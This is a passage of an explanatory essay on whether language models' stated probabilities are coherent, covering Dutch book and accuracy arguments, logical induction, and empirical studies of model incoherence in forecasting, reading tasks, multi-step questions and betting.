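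In the example with light and heavy rain, the bettor won 0.10 on three tickets, so the sure loss per unit of stake is about 0.033. The nearest coherent set moves each probability by that amount, to 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667. Asking about more claims can raise the measure but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the additional tickets. A score of zero on a few claims is therefore weak evidence that the system's other probabilities are coherent.

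A system might also give the same claim different probabilities in separate conversations when users phrase it differently. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) adds a "law of one price" to rule this out. If the system gives 0.7 to "it will rain" and 0.6 to "rain will fall", a bettor can buy a bet on the second for 0.60, sell the same bet on the first for 0.70 and keep 0.10 whether or not it rains.

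### The betting argument

De Finetti's theorem is a piece of mathematics, and it doesn't follow from it alone that anyone should be coherent. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. An agent with credence q in a claim should find it acceptable to buy or sell a ticket on the claim for q.
2. If the agent's credences violate the axioms, some set of such trades guarantees a loss. If they satisfy the axioms, none does.
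3. It is irrational to have credences that make a guaranteed loss acceptable.
4. So an agent's credences should satisfy the axioms.

The second premise is the theorem, and philosophers have attacked the other two.

Incoherent degrees of belief lead to a sure loss only if the agent bets on them. The philosopher David Christensen (1996) reports the common complaint that no clever bookmaker knows people's degrees of belief and can force them to wager. A language model that only answers questions makes no bets. Incoherence can even be profitable. If the system sells a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain for a total of 1.30, a bettor who buys both collects only 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hájek's "Czech Book" argument, in which such sure gains lead to the absurd conclusion that agents ought to violate the probability axioms. Hájek avoids this conclusion by supposing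 that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent agents can then have sure gains too, for instance by paying 0.80 for a pair of tickets that must pay 1, but only incoherent agents accept sure losses.

People who act on an incoherent system's numbers could still lose money. Suppose a system gives one manager of an outdoor festival a 0.70 probability of rain and gives another a 0.60 probability of dry weather. If the first pays 0.70 for a contract that pays 1 if it rains, and the second pays 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if it stays dry, the festival has spent 1.30 to receive 1. This loss requires somebody to offer both contracts at those prices, and most users ask about only one side of a question. But a user who sees only one of the numbers may still be relying on a wrong one. The right probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, so at least one of the system's numbers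 is wrong by 0.15 or more. Half the sure loss is thus a minimum for the system's largest error, and it can be calculated without placing a bet or waiting to see whether it rains.

The first premise also fails for some agents that do bet. Ghosh and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models often declined gambles that were favourable given their stated confidence. A person may dread losing a large sum or, as Ramsey noticed, not bother with a trivial one. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that an agent confident of a claim may still have reason not to pay much for a ticket on it if paying would make the claim false. For example, paying for a ticket on "I will spend nothing today" would make that claim false.

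The argument also assumes that bets that are fair individually are fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. The Dutch book for the third axiom needs three trades, and an agent who considers them together can see that they guarantee a loss and decline one. A defender of the argument can measure payoffs by their value to the agent instead of in money, so that the last $2 counts for more than the first. But the defender must then assume that the values of separate tickets add up, which is close to what the third axiom requires of probabilities.

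The philosopher Brian Hedden found a related assumption in the first premise, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. A ticket bought at price q is fair only if its expected profit, q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q, is zero. This calculation uses 1 − q as the probability of losing, but the incoherent system gives 0.6 to no rain. By the system's own probabilities, buying the rain ticket for 0.70 has an expected profit of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.21, so it should refuse. The expected profit is zero at a price of 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, for the rain ticket and 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, for the other. These prices add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book from the two tickets.

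### Sure loss as inconsistent valuation

Ramsey's main complaint about an agent who broke the laws of probability was that "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered"; he mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing. Many philosophers have followed him in treating the Dutch book as an illustration of this defect. A rain ticket and a no-rain ticket together guarantee a payment of 1. The system values them at 1.30 when someone offers them separately and at 1 when someone offers the payment directly. These valuations conflict even if no one makes either offer, so refusing to bet or meeting a generous bettor would not remove the conflict. Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* went further and replaced his earlier psychological reading of probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

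This reply still assumes that the value of two tickets is the sum of their separate values. It also fits some violations badly. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is 95 per cent confident that it is true, breaks the second axiom but has put only one value on the ticket. Similarly, someone may know that a sentence is either a logical truth or a contradiction but have no idea which. A credence of ½ seems sensible, although this person knows that the ticket is worth either 1 or nothing.

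Christensen tried to remove the argument's connection with action by saying only that a credence "sanctions" certain bets as fair. He later restricted the argument to simple agents who value only money, and inferred that beliefs that are defective in them are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a simple agent's defect lies in the combination of its beliefs and preferences, so the same beliefs might be harmless with other preferences. The entry concludes that, under idealising assumptions about how credences guide valuation, the argument shows that incoherence is an "evaluative defect".

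Whether a person's beliefs must guide valuation in this way is debatable. The assumption is easier to accept for an AI system's stated confidence when users want the number to help them weigh their options. If two such numbers imply conflicting values for the same option, they don't help users weigh it, whether or not the system has beliefs.

### The argument from accuracy

De Finetti's second argument for coherence replaces bets with a penalty for error. The penalty is the sum of the squared gaps for the two claims, measured as in the Brier score.

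| Outcome | Stated pair: 0.7 and 0.6 | Coherent pair: 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| It stays dry | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The coherent pair's penalty is 0.045 lower in both cases, so someone who knew nothing about the weather could tell that this pair was more accurate.

The reason is geometrical. On a graph with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The point (0.7, 0.6) lies off the line, and the shortest path from it meets the line at a right angle at (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras's theorem, the stated pair's squared distance from either outcome exceeds the coherent pair's by the squared length of the path, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. With more claims,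 the coherent sets fill a solid shape with flat sides, and the corners of the shape are the possible outcomes. Dragonevskiy gives the general result that moving an incoherent set to the nearest point of the shape lowers the summed squared error in every outcome by at least the squared distance moved.

James Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued for coherence from this kind of result. Joyce held that credences should be as close to the truth as possible, and that it is therefore irrational to keep one set of credences when another is closer to the truth however things turn out. The argument does not involve money or preferences, so it better suits a system that only reports numbers.

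This depends on how one measures closeness. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce had given no good reason to exclude the unsquared gap. By that measure, the incoherent pair has an error of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if it rains and 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 if it stays dry, and the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 has the same errors. No coherent pair does better in both cases. A pair x and 1 − x has an error of 2(1 − x) if it rains and 2x if it stays dry. These always add up to 2, as 0.9 and 1.1 do, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

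A defender can answer that the unsquared gap is not a proper score, since it rewards a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure for claiming certainty. Joel Predd and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that under any continuous proper score, each incoherent set of probabilities does worse in every outcome than some coherent set, and that no coherent set is beaten in this way. The argument therefore requires a proper score, but not necessarily a squared one. A critic can still object that the definition of properness favours coherence from the start, because it guarantees that a forecaster with coherent probabilities expects to do best by reporting them, but doesn't guarantee this for an incoherent forecaster. Joyce later defended properness by arguing that any coherent set of credences could be the right one for someone who knew the chances, so a score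 should not push that person away from it. This defence relies on a principle connecting credence to chance, such as Lewis's.

Different proper scores can also favor different replacements for an incoherent pair. Suppose errors in the probability of rain count nine times as much as errors in the probability of no rain. A coherent pair then scores better than 0.7 and 0.6 whether or not it rains only if its probability of rain is between about 0.66 and 0.68. If the weights are reversed, that probability has to be between about 0.42 and 0.44. Both scores are proper, but no coherent pair is certain to do better than the original under both. The argument gives good grounds for thinking the incoherent pair is defective, but the choice of a replacement depends on which errors matter most.

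### The coherent dogmatist

Coherence rules out very little. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 per cent. No bettor can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because every forecast comes from a single distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome. A system that is wrongly certain the Dnieper is longer than the Danube is also coherent if it gives probability 0 to the Danube being longer and keeps its other claims about the rivers consistent with that.

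A coherent system can be much less accurate than an incoherent one. If it is certain of rain and the day stays dry, its summed squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, while a system that gives 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has an error of 0.65. This is consistent with the accuracy argument, which says that for each incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is more accurate, not that every coherent set is.

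The three axioms apply only to probabilities held at one time, so the dogmatist can satisfy them without learning from evidence. A system could give coherent probabilities today and completely different coherent ones tomorrow. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for changing probabilities, the new probability of A after learning E should be the old P(A and E)/P(E), written P(A | E).

Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to do otherwise. Suppose an agent gives 0.5 to the barometer falling tonight and 0.8 to rain if it falls, but plans to give rain only 0.6 after seeing it fall. A bookmaker sells the agent three tickets at the agent's current prices:

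| Ticket pays | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | The barometer falls and it rains | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | The barometer doesn't fall | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | The barometer falls | 0.10 |

The agent pays 0.90. If the barometer doesn't fall, the second ticket pays 0.80. If it falls, the third ticket pays 0.20 and the bookmaker buys back the first for 0.60, the agent's new price for rain. Either way, the agent receives 0.80 and loses 0.10 overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following Bas van Fraassen, that the bookmaker's strategy works only against an agent who has settled on a deviant plan in advance. The bookmaker can't exploit someone who changes their probabilities without a plan.

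Conditionalization cannot lower a probability of 1. If P(A) is 1, then P(A | E) is also 1 for every E to which the system gave a probability above zero. A system could therefore obey the probability axioms, update by conditionalization, and remain certain of a falsehood after reading any amount of evidence against it.

### The cost of full coherence

Coherence is a permissive standard, but no real system can fully meet it. The first obstacle is the number of possible outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar sorted each day's return on a stock into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 outcomes over four days, few enough for a computer to search for the best bets directly. Thirty days would give more than a billion billion. Shortcuts exist for some collections of claims, but checking coherence in general is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only moderately with the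 problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A reader's comment on the online essay *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives a small example of why Dutch books can be hard to recognise. There are n claims of the form "p and not q and r", and a ticket on each costs 1 and pays n + 1 if the claim is true. Buying all the tickets costs n, so the buyer is certain to profit exactly when at least one of the claims must be true. Recognising the Dutch book therefore requires working out whether the claims cover every possibility, which is a standard example of a hard logical problem.

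Small groups of claims are much easier to check. Dragonevskiy shows that testing every group up to a fixed size, such as all pairs or all triples of a certain kind, takes a manageable amount of time. But passing these tests doesn't establish that the whole set is coherent. Suppose a hospital has two wards and a system gives a probability of 0.9 to each of three claims: that patients A and B are in different wards, that B and C are, and that A and C are. Any two of these claims can be true together, so each pair of probabilities is coherent. But all three can't be true, so their probabilities can't coherently add up to more than 2, and here they add up to 2.7.

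Mathematics poses a harder problem than numbers of outcomes. The second axiom requires a probability of 1 for whatever must be true, which on the usual reading includes every mathematical theorem. A coherent system would therefore have to give the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7 a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly say 0.1, but that doesn't satisfy the axiom, and guessing 0 or 1 satisfies it only by luck. A faster computer couldn't remove the problem completely, because no general procedure exists for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth.

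Some philosophers conclude that coherence is an ideal for perfect reasoners. Others change what counts as a sure loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew (2020) counts a loss as sure only if it occurs in every possibility still open to the agent. Someone who doesn't know whether the digit is a 7 has both possibilities open, so a degree of belief of 0.1 that it is a 7 is allowed. This seems reasonable for a single claim, but it is unclear which possibilities are open to a system that could rule some out with another minute of calculation.

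### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues answer that question by limiting the bettors' computing time. They describe a market in mathematical claims. Each day the system posts a price for every claim it considers, a theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list, and traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is a program whose running time on day n must stay below some fixed power of n, so it cannot profit from facts that take far longer than that to compute. The system is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

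This requirement allows some incoherence that de Finetti's theorem rules out. A logical inductor's prices may be incoherent on any particular day, and a trader may make some money from them. But if its prices for a claim and its negation added up to 1.30 every day, a simple trader could sell it both tickets daily, gaining 0.30 each time, and the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eliminate any pattern of incoherence that a fast trader could keep exploiting. If no fast trader can predict whether remote digits of π are 7s better than by guessing, the inductor's prices for such claims approach 0.1. The price of a particular claim moves towards 0 or 1 when the prover settles it.

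Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to values that satisfy the probability axioms. In the limit, the price of a claim is 1 only if the claim is provable, which rules out certainty about anything the prover can never establish. They give an algorithm that meets the requirement, but it is far too slow for practical use. The main guarantees hold eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes, so they do little to restrict the number a system states today.

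## Whether language models' stated probabilities behave like degrees of belief

If a person gives 70 per cent to rain and 60 per cent to no rain, either their degrees of belief are incoherent or they have misreported them. A language model might give the same two numbers without having any degree of belief about the weather. Researchers can measure fairly easily how incoherent a model's answers are, but it is harder to say what the incoherence is evidence of.

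### From output probabilities to credences

Mentalist philosophers think degrees of belief, or credences, are real mental states that, along with desires, cause behaviour, while behaviourists think they are numbers that a theorist works out from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe confidence to language models have the mentalist view in mind, because they cite as evidence what the models report and how often the models give each answer, rather than the models' choices.

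The evidence for such mental states is limited. A probe, which is a small separate network trained on a model's internal activity, can predict better than chance whether the sentence the model is processing is true. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that this information need not take the form of beliefs, and that beliefs need not come with a number between 0 and 1. A model's own report that it is 70 per cent sure is also weak evidence, because models learn to write such sentences by imitating people.

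Even if models have credences, researchers need a rule for inferring them from something observable. Keeling and Street examine three such rules, which they call bridge principles. All three start from the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose a user asks whether the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, and the model gives these probabilities to the first word of its answer:

| First word | Probability |
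|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other affirmations, such as "sure" | 0.15 |
| "No" and other denials | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.10 |
| Words that don't answer the question | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence that the Danube is longer with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. This fails because "sure" affirms the claim just as well. The additive principle adds the probabilities of all the affirmations, which raises the credence to 0.65. But doing the same for the denials gives a credence of 0.20 that the Danube is not longer, and the two credences sum to 0.85 instead of 1. Under this principle, the model would be incoherent merely because it might have given a reply that neither affirms nor denies the claim.

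The normalised principle divides the probability of the affirmations by the combined probability of the affirmations and denials, which gives 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76. Keeling and Street reject it because it discards "probably" along with the irrelevant words, although "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim. Including the word would be difficult because no obvious formula combines the degree of confidence it conveys with the 0.10 probability the model gives it. All three principles also depend on how the user words the question. The probabilities may change if it begins "Is it true that", and there is no reason to treat either wording as the better guide to the credence.

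Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a definition of credence very close to the normalised principle. They add up the probabilities of all the ways a model might assent to "Is it the case that p?" and divide by the total for assent and dissent. They leave out hedged answers because, in their view, how strongly a model believes something is separate from whether its words match that strength. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about "probably", but the definition still relies on one wording of the question. Hofweber and colleagues add that the definition would not work for a model that can lie.

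Hofweber and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether anyone should expect a language model to be coherent. A toaster isn't irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, and the same might be true of language models. The researchers argue that a state counts as a belief only if being false makes it defective. An imagined scene, for example, can be false without being defective. The same goes for the internal states of a model trained only to predict text, which work properly if they predict the text, whether or not it is true. The training text also contains contradictions, so a model that reproduced them would be working as intended.

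Coherence norms may apply to a model that receives images of the world, that was trained on text people selected for its truth, or whose later training rewards truthful answers. Chat models such as ChatGPT have had this later training. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness here, since human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

Users can require a system's probabilities to be coherent without settling whether it has degrees of belief, just as they can require a spreadsheet's columns to add up. But incoherent answers might be a sign of irrationality if the system does have degrees of belief, whereas otherwise they are only poor output.

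### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave every model the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return could be below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 or above. These four ranges combine into 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

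They then calculated the model's guaranteed loss per unit of stake with a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the 14 stakes and the bettor's profit. The main constraint is that the bets earn at least that profit in each of the four ranges.

In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two smaller ranges make up the larger one, but their probabilities add to only 0.7833. As with the tickets on light and heavy rain, a bettor can profit whatever happens. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each smaller range for 0.2611 altogether, sells a third of a ticket on the larger range for 0.2722, and keeps the difference of about 0.011.

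The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its average guaranteed loss was 0.002, so changing each probability by about 0.2 percentage points would typically have been enough to make the set coherent. The loss reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding cannot explain these figures, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding to that precision adds at most 0.00005 to the loss. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average loss of 0.199, so making its answers coherent would typically have required changing at least one probability by 20 percentage points. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

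Accuracy varied far less than coherence. The best Brier score was 0.197 and the worst was 0.216, while the largest guaranteed loss was almost a hundred times the smallest. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because nobody can predict much about tomorrow's return from the last 60. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often they fell in each range would score about 0.205 on these 14 events. The Brier score is also an average over all the events, so a large inconsistency between two of them can have little effect on it. Suppose a forecaster is coherent except that it gives 20 percentage points too much to one event and 20 points too much to that event's negation. A bettor could guarantee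 a profit of 0.2 per unit of stake, but the forecaster's Brier score would be worse by only 0.08/14, or about 0.006.

Questions that combined two stocks or several days produced more incoherence. This could have been because there were more questions, since adding questions can never lower the measure. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size. Some sets contained all the joint events needed to reconstruct a simpler event, while others contained joint events that could not fully reconstruct any simpler event. The average guaranteed loss was higher for the sets that allowed full reconstruction, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

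Further experiments, all on GPT-OSS-120B, varied how the questions were asked. When the model received all 14 questions in a single query, the guaranteed loss fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its negation also made the answers more coherent, but pairing events with a looser logical connection made them less coherent than asking about each event alone. Incoherence fell when the prompt stated how many of the past returns had fallen in each range, but rose substantially when the prompt told the model to count them itself and use the shares as a starting point, or when it included a news headline about the company.

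Irrelevant remarks from the user also made the answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Incoherence increased most when the user felt "really optimistic about this" or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. The second increase is partly excusable, because every question included the same remark, so the user told the model in one session that an event was about 70 per cent likely and in another that its negation was. A forecaster who gave some weight to the user's opinion each time would become incoherent across the sessions without making a mistake in any of them. Incoherence also increased when users mentioned that they had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent, and those increases don't have the same excuse.

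### A statement and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested coherence on reading tasks in which exactly one of three labels applies. In 100 items, the task was to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to say whether passages from a medical study support an answer of yes, no or inconclusive to its research question. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once per item which label was right. The questions stated that exactly one label applied.

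They compared two systems. Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe, answers questions with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model, and Li and colleagues obtained its probabilities in two ways. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer and rescaled them to add up to 1, and they separately asked the model to write down a probability. These are the results for the 480 pairs consisting of a statement and its negation:

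| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both above 50% | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both below 50% | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The guaranteed loss on such a pair is half the distance of its sum from 1, so these averages correspond to losses of 0.032, 0.147 and 0.061 per unit of stake. Jev did best on average. Qwen's written probabilities were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but those errors were much larger. Qwen's written probabilities were also coarse, with 70 per cent of them either 0.05 or 0.95.

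Judged by its first-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", the probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement that it applied and 0.42 for the statement that it didn't. Trouble with the word "not" cannot fully explain this, because the probabilities fell even further short of the coherent average when the researchers replaced "not entailment" and similar phrases with a choice between the other two labels. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" don't explain it either, because the gap between the two systems was larger without them.

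A system can also look coherent just because it gives extreme probabilities, which leave less room for the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to something other than 1. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave the original statement nearly the same probability. On these pairs, Jev's average distance from 1 fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257.

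When the researchers asked Jev about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. People make the same kind of error. According to support theory, a psychological account of probability judgement, people's probabilities add up to about 1 for a claim and its negation, but to more than 1 for three or more exhaustive possibilities. As Li and colleagues note, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models' incoherence resembled that of people. The resemblance isn't general, however, because Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71.

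The total of 1.14 also shows a calibration error, which can be detected without knowing the right answers. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the average probability for a single label should be 0.333, but Jev's was 0.380. A calibration test that used only the question "Which label applies?" would have missed this error because Jev's probabilities for that question always add up to 1. Its probability for the same label differed by an average of 0.09 between the two kinds of question, so a business that sets a threshold using one kind could make different decisions if it later used the other.

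Asking Jev all ten questions about an item in one request did not change its coherence, but GPT-OSS-120B became almost fully coherent when it received its questions together. GPT-OSS-120B can reason in text before it answers, and may have compared the events while doing so. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so it is unclear whether Jev can do anything similar.

Qwen's first-token results also pose a problem for Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence, because Li and colleagues' readout is a simple version of that definition. If the definition is right, Qwen has a credence of 0.11 that the typical "entailment" label applies and 0.42 that it does not, which is a severe failure of rationality. One could instead conclude that the probability of saying "yes" is a poor measure of belief. Qwen's written probabilities somewhat support this conclusion, since they have less than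 half the average error and tend to err in the opposite direction.

### Questions with two steps

Matta and colleagues asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking each question 16 times and estimated its credences from how often its answers agreed. For comparison, they collected the model's written confidence and its P(True), the probability it gave to the token for "true".

Written confidence and P(True) were nearly always close to 100 per cent, even for conflicting answers to the same question. For a typical factual question, the written confidences in the model's different answers added up to about 6, and the P(True) values to about 5, when neither total should exceed 1. These extreme confidences looked coherent on some other tests. For instance, the probability that two things are both true should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, which holds when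 all three probabilities are 1. Sampling cannot produce totals above 1, because the shares of the different answers always add up to exactly 1.

Matta and colleagues' best-known result concerns two-step questions. "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" requires identifying the director and then that person's birthplace. They compared the model's confidence in its answer to the full question with its confidence after they told it the right answer to the first step. They reasoned that the second task is strictly easier, so confidence should never be lower on it. By the sampling measure, confidence was lower for 31 per cent of the questions, and they concluded that the model violates the rules of probability.

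But a coherent model can lose confidence when it is told who the director was. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident, wrongly, that Ridley Scott directed *Fight Club*, and 95 per cent confident that Scott was born in South Shields. It should then be at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, confident that the film's director was born in South Shields. If it is told that David Fincher was the director, it has to name Fincher's birthplace instead, and its best guess might deserve only 30 per cent confidence. The second task is easier for someone who already knows that Fincher directed the film, but this model thought Scott did.

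The same point can be made in general terms. Let b be the model's credence in the right answer to the first step, let c be its confidence in its answer to the full question, and let c′ be its confidence after learning the right first step. Then c is an average of two numbers. One is the probability of its answer given the right first step, which has weight b and is at most c′. The other is the probability of its answer given any other first step, which has weight 1 − b and is at most 1. It follows that

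c − c′ ≤ (1 − b)(1 − c′).

A fall in confidence is incoherent only if it is larger than this. In the example, b is at most 0.1 and c′ is 0.3. If b is exactly 0.1, confidence can fall by up to 0.63 without incoherence, and it falls by about 0.56. If the model had been certain of the right director, any fall would be incoherent. Matta and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the right first step for another test, so they could have applied this limit.

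That other test has the same flaw. It requires the model's confidence in the full answer to equal its confidence in the right first step times its confidence in the second step. In the example, that product is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, but a coherent confidence in the full answer would be about 0.86. The equation holds only if the model could not reach the same final answer through a different director.

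Random variation could also account for some of the 31 per cent. If the model's true rate of agreement were 70 per cent for both tasks, two sets of 16 samples would show a higher rate for the full question about 42 per cent of the time. Each of these cases would count as a violation unless the researchers ignored small differences, so the 31 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often the model is incoherent.

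### Whether sampling reveals credences

Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that the frequencies in a model's samples equal its credences. They accept that an apparent violation might mean only that this assumption is false, and argue that the estimates would still be unfit for uses that need coherent probabilities. This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it doesn't support their description of the violations as failures of the model itself.

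It is doubtful that sampling frequencies match a model's credences, because the frequencies depend on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. Keeling and Street argue that credences, if models have them, belong to the model and cannot depend on a setting that the user picks. They suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, since developers typically use it in training. They also recommend sampling from all tokens rather than excluding the less probable ones, as some methods do. They know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies match the model's credences even under these conditions.

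Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales them to add up to 1. This can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gets the first step right 80 per cent of the time, the second step right 80 per cent of the time given the first, and the full question right 64 per cent of the time, as the product rule requires. Suppose also that each question has a one-word answer and only one wrong alternative. At a temperature of 0.5, both 80 per cent rates rise to 94 per cent, so the product rule now requires 89 per cent for the full question, but that rate rises only to 76 per cent. Temperature has less predictable effects on a model that reasons at length before answering, as the model in the main experiment does.

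The paper also reports that common interventions reduce calibration error while leaving violations of this kind unchanged. The detailed results are more mixed.

| Change | Calibration error | Deviation from the product rule | Difference between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on human feedback | 0.365 to 0.325 | 15% worse | Not quoted |
| Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step | 0.271 to 0.212 | 0.244 to 0.144 | 0.498 to 0.488 |
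| Taking 16 samples instead of 4 | 0.436 to 0.339 | Not quoted | 0.438 to 0.508 |

The stated probabilities still changed with paraphrasing, but step-by-step reasoning reduced the deviation from the product rule by 41 per cent. The samples were also small. The error margins in the paper imply that only about 40 two-step questions counted for each model, and with that few, a worsening of 15 per cent could be due to chance.

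### Acting on a stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence measures a belief in Ramsey's sense, it should predict what the model does. The Qwen2.5 models that declined favourable gambles despite stating a confidence of 90 or higher are evidence against that interpretation. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports broader tests on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

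The betting test used each model's probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model was then shown the market's probability and asked to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs. The best bet depends on the instructions. A bettor who wants the highest expected winnings should put the whole $100 on whichever side is underpriced. A bettor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their money, which penalises large losses more heavily, should stake only part of it. If the bettor's probability is p and the market price is a lower number m, that share is (p − m)/(1 − m). For heads on a fair coin with a market price of 0.25, it is a third, or about $33.

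GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bets on a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic. On the real questions, each model bet at most 79 per cent of the time on the side its stated probability favoured, and several, including the GPT models, bet on the other side more than half the time. In most cases with the logarithmic goal, betting nothing would have been closer to the best bet than what the models did.

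The models saw the market price only when they placed their bets. A sensible forecaster might revise their probability on seeing it, but that doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side. If a model's probability for an event is 80 per cent and the market's is 30 per cent, moving partway towards the market still leaves the model above 30 per cent, so it should still bet on the event. Even if it adopted the market's probability completely, it would have no reason to bet against the event.

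A better explanation might be that the models bet on the outcome they rated more likely instead of the one that was underpriced. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance when the market gives it 75 per cent should bet against it, even though it rates the event more likely than not. The coin test could not detect this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely than the other.

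In another test, Pal and colleagues asked trivia questions and offered a search tool that the models were to use only if they were unsure. They assumed no particular threshold for being unsure and checked only whether models searched less often when their confidence was higher. Most did, but the relationship was moderate, and it was close to zero for Mistral's written confidence and Llama's token probabilities. In a third test, they told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. Models generally kept the answers in which they had more confidence, but this relationship was also far from perfect. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this most consistently, and the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones.

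Better-calibrated models were not much more consistent in their actions. Across the tests, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. With only seven models, a correlation of 0.17 could easily be due to chance, but the true relationship could also be substantial. Pal and colleagues also found that written confidence and sample agreement had similar calibration errors, 0.127 and 0.117, but agreement predicted behaviour much better. However, they used sample agreement only in the test where models were told they were wrong, and only on the open models, so the two measures were not compared on the same tests and models.

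### What incoherent answers show

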